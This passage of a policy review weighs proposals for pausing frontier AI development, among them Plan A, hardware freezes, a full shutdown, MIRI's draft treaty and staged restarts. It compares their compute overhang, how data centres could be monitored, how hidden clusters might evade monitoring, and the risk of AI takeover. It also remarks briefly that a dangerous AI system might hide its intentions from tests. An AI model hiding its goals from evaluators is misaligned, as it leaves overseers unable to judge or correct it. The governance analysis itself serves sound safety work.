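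Unused methods build up along with chips. A country or company that broke the deal could immediately use all the published methods that the Consortium had banned. Some would probably work poorly at large scale, but a developer with thousands of times as much compute as before could quickly find out which ones worked.

The number of projects able to reach superintelligence quickly would grow during the 2030s, as more countries and companies acquired enough chips and everyone learned the same methods. Forethought thinks this would make the pause less stable. If a project could reach superintelligence in a week, each government would have to worry that another might try, and would be tempted to go first. China would also start any new race in a much stronger position than today, because under Plan A it would nearly catch up with the United States in compute and get access to all published research.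 Forethought considers this a serious drawback, but one outweighed by the plan's reduction in the risk of AI takeover.

### Destroying the new chips

Plan A's main answer to this problem is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, which should return both to roughly the compute they had before. The idea resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under that arrangement, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI. Plan A writes the threat into the agreement and makes it easier to carry out.

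The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each side's new chips would need regular coded messages from the other side to keep running. Kokotajlo hopes destroying data centres far from either country's cities would be much less likely to start a world war. But it would not get rid of the published methods, so even if it worked perfectly, a new race would probably be faster than the one in 2030.

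For the threat to work, a government has to discover a violation and respond before the explosion is over. In Plan A, data centres publish records of their research continuously, so rival companies and foreign scientists, as well as officials, can notice a dangerous project. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits, which would leave weeks between visits. Forethought fears that even a few days' delay could be too long. If discovery, debate and action took three days, that would be about a fifth of a two-week explosion but longer than the whole of a 14-hour one. The same inspection system would therefore protect the deal less well each year, unless experiments that take a fixed time slowed the explosion down.

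Forethought is most concerned that governments would choose not to enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, a country that enforces the deal by destroying its rival's data centres also expects to lose its own, which would discourage it from doing so. If the United States broke the agreement, China could accept the loss of both countries' new data centres or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would not help China win, because the United States would already have learned more and would still have more old chips. Forethought estimates that the destruction would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

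The economic cost would also be enormous. The two sides would have to destroy chip factories and robot industries as well, or the country that broke the deal could quickly rebuild. By then these industries would make up most of the physical economy. A later president might not share the original fear of AI takeover. Involving more countries would complicate the deal, since the United States might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy.

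Kokotajlo agrees that the costs are huge and thinks they should be, so that governments destroy data centres only to prevent something worse, not over a trade dispute. When 80,000 Hours asked whether a government might refuse to act, Kokotajlo accepted that it might, especially if alignment research had gone well and a disaster looked unlikely. The other country would then go ahead despite the threat. Kokotajlo still considers this much better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and governments would have judged the remaining risk fairly low.

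The reply makes a reasonable case for Plan A over no deal, provided governments can judge the risk. It is less convincing as a case for letting chips accumulate, because a deal that froze hardware would also provide those years and leave much less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls a hardware freeze "a very reasonable alternative" and says the worry behind it is real.

### Freezing hardware and letting software improve

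Under this alternative, governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better methods. Kokotajlo explains that a collapse of the deal would then be less abrupt, because developers would first have to build the chips that had been held back. Based on Epoch AI's lead times, that would take years. After a deal that held back methods but not chips, developers could start improving methods again immediately, using chips they already had.

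The main disadvantage is that developers would have to make AI more capable by changing how it works. They might adopt neuralese earlier, before they had learned to supervise it. Forethought calls this a big drawback but notes that developers would eventually have to learn to align such systems under Plan A too. The choice is between doing so with help from the stronger AI that Plan A would provide, and doing so with weaker AI and fewer chips in reserve.

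Better methods would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. Forethought suggests strengthening security and favouring methods that work only with very large amounts of compute. Companies could also design their software to run well only on their own specialised hardware.

Forethought and the AI Futures Project both appeal to reversibility but mean different things by it. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, wants to be able to undo progress, which is possible with chips but not with algorithms. Forethought wants to be able to change the policy. A government that freezes hardware first can later allow more chips, though building them takes time, whereas one that lets the number of chips grow would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course. Forethought therefore leans towards freezing hardware first but isn't sure which approach is safer.

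That seems the better starting point if governments doubt that they would ever destroy the chips, since the option to destroy them would then be of little use. The case for starting with hardware is stronger if leaked methods would soon let small secret projects catch up, because no later policy could make those methods secret again.

A looser variant would limit the supply of compute without controlling methods. Governments would not have to judge every new training method, and counting factories is easier. A member of Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, expects heavy limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress enough to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That estimate is very uncertain because studies conflict on how much compute researchers need to develop new methods. If they need little, AI would keep improving and the limit would gain much less time.

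### Shutting everything down

Plan S stops frontier AI development completely. The authors consider it a serious option, possibly better than Plan A, but they expect the agreement to break down eventually and the race to resume. Kokotajlo would find Plan S more attractive if a deal could last for decades. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, already prefers it. According to Mowshowitz, Soares expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

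One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan noticed that Plan S as written lets chip factories expand and chip research continue. Such a shutdown would leave a large overhang. At the rate of hardware progress that Belrose assumed, twenty years would bring a 256-fold gain for the same money. Under the fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion would then be nearly 50 times faster once companies had bought the chips. The reader thought this could make the shutdown harmful on balance and proposed also banning research on more efficient chips.

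Other readers wanted to dismantle chip production. Under their proposal, governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and disperse the engineers who know how to use them. One reader guessed that rebuilding the chip industry and training leading AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate a new deal.

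Nobody in the discussion had a detailed study of how long rebuilding would take. Another reader cited press reports that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, had built a prototype in China by 2025. The government reportedly wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. The reader said the effort began in about 2019, so even experienced engineers with state support seem to need most of a decade. A country that kept its drawings and some of its staff might need less.

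The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips matters little while open projects have far more and keep advancing, but if everyone else has stopped, a secret project could improve its methods tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and take the lead. The reader who proposed dismantling thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not run such a project, and that a secret AI would be less dangerous in a world with few chips and robots.

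The table compares what each plan would leave behind.

| Plan | What builds up | What leaks | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips, robots, banned methods | Published methods | Governments can destroy chips but may refuse to |
| Hardware frozen, software slow | More capable AI, few new chips | New methods, unless security is good | More chips can come later, but methods are permanent |
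| Limits on compute only | Methods that need more chips than anyone has | Methods that run on few chips | The limits are easy to relax, but methods are permanent |
| Plan S as written | Better chips and more factories | Little new AI research, but secret projects can catch up | Easy to end, with a fast race afterwards |
| Plan S with chip production dismantled | Very little | Knowledge of how to make chips | Rebuilding takes years, perhaps more than a decade |

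### What the choice depends on

Whether Plan A is safer than no deal depends on the chance that it collapses and on how dangerous AI would have been without it. If p is the chance of collapse, the total risk under the deal is

p × (risk after a collapse) + (1 − p) × (risk if the deal holds).

Setting this equal to the risk without a deal gives the highest chance of collapse at which the deal is still worth making. The risks in the first three columns are only illustrations.

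| Risk without a deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk after a collapse | Deal is safer if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 57% |
| 99% | 15% | 99.9% | 99% |

Forethought similarly argues that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster changes little. But if the risk is about 10 per cent because a compute shortage would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avert. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in the present race, and puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. On those estimates, the deal is well worth its risks. Someone who expects AI to stay fairly safe without a deal should be much more wary of it.

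The chance of collapse is hard to estimate. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American and Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In the scenario, AI systems become reliable lie detectors in 2037, so governments can ask each other's officials whether they are cheating. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, the deal should be more stable from then on. One of the authors thinks such detectors are about two-thirds likely under the plan. If they worked, they would reduce the chance of a collapse while the danger from one was growing.

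The choice between pausing hardware and pausing software also depends on the risks while a deal holds. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if the deal holds and the stock of chips keeps growing, and 20 per cent if it holds and hardware is frozen, so that developers have to rely on new methods, and that a collapse raises these risks to 80 and 50 per cent. If both deals are equally likely to collapse, freezing hardware is safer when the chance of collapse is above 25 per cent. But Forethought expects large stocks of chips to make a collapse more likely. If the chance of collapse were 20 per cent with a growing stock and 10 per cent with frozen hardware, the total risks would be 24 and 23 per cent, making the freeze slightly safer.

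## Rules for watching an AI pause and for ending it

A pause is less likely to collapse if each party can see that the others are keeping to it. Chips and data centres are easier to monitor because they take up space and use electricity, but research on AI methods is hard to observe from outside, as warhead design was during the test moratorium.

### What an observer could see

New chips are the easiest to track, because very few factories make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, so inspectors at a handful of sites could count chips as they left. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

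The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach that limit, and how useful the MIRI team thinks three methods would be to a foreign government looking for those clusters.

| H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity use | Sales records |
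|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little use | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Little use | Little use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use | Very useful |

Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the hardest to monitor. Such a cluster could break the limit in under two weeks, yet it draws only about one megawatt, roughly as much as a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An operator could also hide its consumption by generating its own power. Satellite images and electricity records work best together, since a building that looks like a warehouse may use far too much electricity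 for one.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Inspectors could stay on site. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. Meters could record patterns of power use, and automatic spot checks could rerun a small sample of the declared work. IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that none of the new verification technologies was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to inspect data centres on a large scale or switch them off.

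Research is the hardest activity to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on it, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organisations. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so other governments might notice if these people disappeared into a secret programme. But a few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

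Even a perfect count of chips would give little warning of a breakout, because a company that serves customers stays ready to train without needing a special readiness programme like Safeguard C. Inspectors might have only hours or days between a government's decision and the start of a forbidden training run. The rules therefore need to make the run and the related research take a long time.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

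The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar problem, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. They let Iran keep fewer centrifuges and capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. They aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to at least a year. Before the deal, American officials had estimated it at two to three months. A year would give other governments time to discover a violation, argue about it and respond.

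The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By early 2023 an American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days. The breakout time took years to fall because the deal had limited Iran's stocks of uranium and centrifuges, which Iran then had to rebuild.

A proposal from September 2026 would define an AI pause in the same way. Governments would choose limits that kept every developer at least two to three years from dangerous capability, rather than freezing AI at its present level. Under the proposal, AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The estimate of the time remaining could easily be wrong, so the target is long enough that the true figure should still be at least a year.

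Governments could lengthen breakout time by allowing only weaker models or by allowing each developer fewer chips. A developer with a strong model and few chips might have the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and twice as many chips. If somebody published a more efficient training method, the authority would tighten one of these limits. The proposal assumes that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so meeting its target breakout time would mean sharply cutting developers' access to chips, destroying the strongest existing models, or both.

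Destroying models is much harder to verify than removing centrifuges. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte of storage. A government that destroyed its copies could therefore still fail to convince a rival that it had.

### Why AI breakout time is harder to set

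Unlike Iran's uranium, which did not make its centrifuges spin faster, a capable AI system can speed up the research that produces its successor. The remaining time then shrinks faster than the remaining capability gap. In Gan's model, capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months. The table compares the time left from different points in that rise with the time left if progress were steady.

| Capability at which the limit is set | Months left with steady progress | Months left in Gan's scenario |
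|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 13.5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 1 |

A limit set halfway up the scale would look cautious but leave less than three months of warning. Setting it a quarter of the way up by mistake, instead of at the bottom, would shorten the warning by 11 months. The scale for uranium enrichment is also misleading, because most of the work needed for a bomb is already done when uranium is low-enriched. Physicists can calculate exactly how much has been done, whereas nobody can measure with comparable precision how close an AI system is to being dangerous.

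Breakout time can also fall while everyone obeys the rules, because the stock of chips grows. In Gan's two-country example, a follower that cheated in the thirty-second month of a three-year pause would need only about four months to catch up. A pause defined by breakout time would need steadily tighter limits to stay as safe as on its first day, unless governments also froze the stock of chips.

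### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but they chose limits on training compute because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Their numbers are first guesses, which they expect negotiators to revise.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
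| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The ban's compute limit is deliberately set below what some models had already used, to leave a margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about three times the compute the draft would allow.

Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared and monitored site. They could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, on alternatives to machine learning, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

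If the research rules worked, training methods and chip designs would improve very little, but the number of chips could still grow. The draft allows but does not require its governing council, initially the United States and China, to cap annual chip production so that no country builds up the means for a rapid breakout. Whether the council does so probably matters more for the size of a later jump than the training thresholds do. A country that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in three hours and complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months.

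Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They estimate that dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against dismantling because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect monitoring and the threat of force to deter a breakout. Their draft allows sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

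A party could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. That is much more warning than the two days between the Soviet announcement and the first explosion in 1961, and giving up the hardware would in principle remove most of the compute overhang before the restrictions ended. But a country that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and forcing the United States or China to give them up could mean war, so the clause looks more useful against smaller countries.

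### Thresholds that lose their force

A fixed limit on training compute grows weaker as methods improve. According to Barnett, who also works at MIRI, developers can then train more dangerous models without crossing the limit, and clusters too small for anyone to monitor become large enough to matter. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

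The second effect can be large. Under MIRI's draft, 16 H100s could operate without monitoring. They would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long the same chips would need, as methods improved, to match the model that run would have produced at the start.

| Years into the pause | Methods improve 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
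| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 11 months | 12 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 | 7 months | 4 weeks | 18 hours |

The first rate might apply if a research ban stopped most progress. At the second rate, a government would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations after three years to keep the permitted capability the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that important methods help less at small scale, which suggests that small clusters would gain more slowly than the second rate. But Barnett expects controls on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

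Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limits. The panel would have grounds to lower them whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than any earlier model. The researchers want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament, so a legal mechanism for such revisions exists. The panel would learn of secret methods for reducing compute only if an informant revealed them or an inspector found them.

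Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If they disagreed, the old limit would return even though better methods had made it too loose. A safer rule would lower the threshold on a published schedule unless both countries agreed to hold it steady. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, are too far apart to keep the threshold up to date if methods improve threefold each year.

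Barnett considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends tracking chips now, even if governments never decide to pause. That seems sensible whatever one thinks of a pause, because the cost is fairly low and governments could not easily reconstruct missing records later.

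### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project has proposed four rules that the US government could impose on its own, starting with the simplest and later moving to others that are harder to run.

The first is the stopgap already described, a full pause in which companies may use their compute only for outside customers. The government could start it with almost no preparation, but it lets the most chips, data and methods accumulate. If the pause lapsed before the rule meant to replace it was in place, companies could put that whole stock into training at once.

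The second rule reserves most compute for work other than making AI more capable. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability work. The government would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to discourage them from passing off capability work as safety work. The group still assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute for capability work would. Auditors would test internal models, and the government would adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

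Companies would keep learning from new training runs under this rule, so they would store up fewer untried methods than under a full pause. But if the minimums disappeared, they could suddenly switch most of their chips to capability research. A company that raised the share of its compute spent on that research from 5 to 50 per cent would have ten times as much compute for it, which in Gan's model makes research about three times as fast. The government could avoid this jump by lowering the minimums a few points at a time, which makes this the easiest of the four rules to end gradually.

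Under the third rule, companies could train whatever they liked but could use only older models in AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier, a wait about twenty times as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. The rule would hold back the research ability of the newest models, which companies could use immediately if the rule ended, but it would not build up idle chips. Nine months of improvement might matter little when progress is slow but could be enormous during a software-driven intelligence explosion. Shortening the wait month by month would spread out the effect. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

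The fourth rule sets a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. A company that had to stop might still store up chips and methods, but it could not legally use them all at once when it resumed, because the assessors would count the danger of the sudden jump in capability. On this point, the risk ceiling deals with overhang better than the other three rules.

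The weakness of the risk ceiling is that the risk estimates would be judgments. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The evaluation group METR already examines some companies' risks, but its assessment gives no numerical estimates of the kind this rule requires. The AI Futures Project calls the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system and admits that the ceiling would need more preparation.

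None of the four has had a real trial, and the group's figures for the second and third come from its own model of AI progress. The group recommends pilots, beginning with a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent.

All four could also end badly because of China. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since it would have less to copy. If Chinese dominance seemed imminent, the United States could speed up again. Like the resumption of testing in 1961, that restart would be driven by alarm at a rival. But the overhang would be smaller than after a long international pause, because one year of growth at Epoch AI's rate multiplies the stock of chips by only 3.3.

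### Ending a pause in steps

Of the ways to end a moratorium, sudden expiry has the worst record, although rivalry explains part of the rush that followed the naval treaties and the test moratorium. A fixed end date for an AI pause would also encourage companies to stockpile chips and prepare their largest training runs for the first permitted day.

A government could instead cap the compute that companies use for capability research and raise the cap in steps. Suppose the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year during a three-year pause, making it 36 times larger by the end, and keeps growing at that rate afterward. The table shows how long a cap that starts at the pre-pause level would take to catch up with the stock.

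| Yearly increase in the cap | Time until all the chips are in use |
|---|---|
| 3.3 times | Never |
| 10 times | 3.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.3 years |
| 100 times | 1 year |

In the first row, progress resumes at its old speed, which is the replay identity in practice. Even at a tenfold yearly increase, which is very fast, using up the backlog would take longer than the pause.

But a cap on chips does not stop developers from using methods they accumulated during the pause. If methods had improved threefold a year during a three-year pause, developers would have 27 times as much effective compute on the first day under the old limit. To restart at the old level of effective compute, the government would have to set the first cap at one twenty-seventh of the old one, which companies that had waited three years would strongly oppose.

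The case for a staged restart rests on models and arithmetic, because no government has tried one with AI. The closest historical support is the partial relaxation of the recombinant DNA guidelines, but that field had no large stock of idle equipment.

### Waiting for evidence of safety

A pause could also last until researchers show that it is safe to resume training. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open, and no existing test would settle whether these conditions hold.

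Releasing everything at once after such a finding would be a mistake, because the evidence would come from weaker systems than those developers were about to build. Scher and colleagues stress that methods which work on AI too weak to take control may fail on AI that could. It would be safer to make each increase in the cap depend on evidence from the previous one. Each decision would then concern a system only slightly more capable than the ones researchers had already studied, and a bad result would stop the next increase.

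Rules can also bring restrictions back automatically. IFP proposes a rule under which companies work normally until automated AI research passes a danger threshold, then move staff and compute towards serving customers, safety work and defences. It wants the government's AI testing centre to draft the thresholds in advance, since officials would have little time to write them during a crisis.

Under the Iran deal, United Nations sanctions would return automatically 30 days after a participant complained of a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no single country could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move. The clause avoided a veto as designed, but by then Iran had spent years enriching uranium far beyond the deal's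 limits, and sanctions could not restore the one-year breakout time.

With AI, a restored ban could stop the next training run but could not remove a dangerous model that already existed. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a handful, and nobody can prove that all copies are gone. The rule for restoring the ban therefore has to take effect well before models become dangerous. That means some false alarms, and each one gives companies and governments a reason to weaken the rule.

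### A pause that nobody dares to lift

Critics of a long pause have also raised the opposite worry, that if people can foresee a leap in capability when the pause ends, they may refuse to end it or may lift it extremely slowly. Every extra year adds chips and methods, which makes the feared jump larger and the decision to end the pause harder. Demanding proof of safety could also prolong the pause, because a dangerous AI system might hide its intentions and no existing test can rule that out.

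Temporary halts sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Germany did not keep them shut for fear of a sudden surge in nuclear power, so the case supports the claim that pauses can become entrenched, but not the claim that fear of overhang entrenches them. There is no good historical example of a government that kept a ban mainly because it feared the rebound.

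A pause that never ends may be the best outcome for someone who thinks advanced AI would probably be disastrous, but everyone else could lose a great deal, including cures for diseases. A permanent pause would also become harder to enforce if methods kept improving, since governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and more people. A pause kept in place by fear of the jump in capability when it ends could therefore still collapse, and the stock of chips would by then be larger than if governments had begun a staged restart years earlier.
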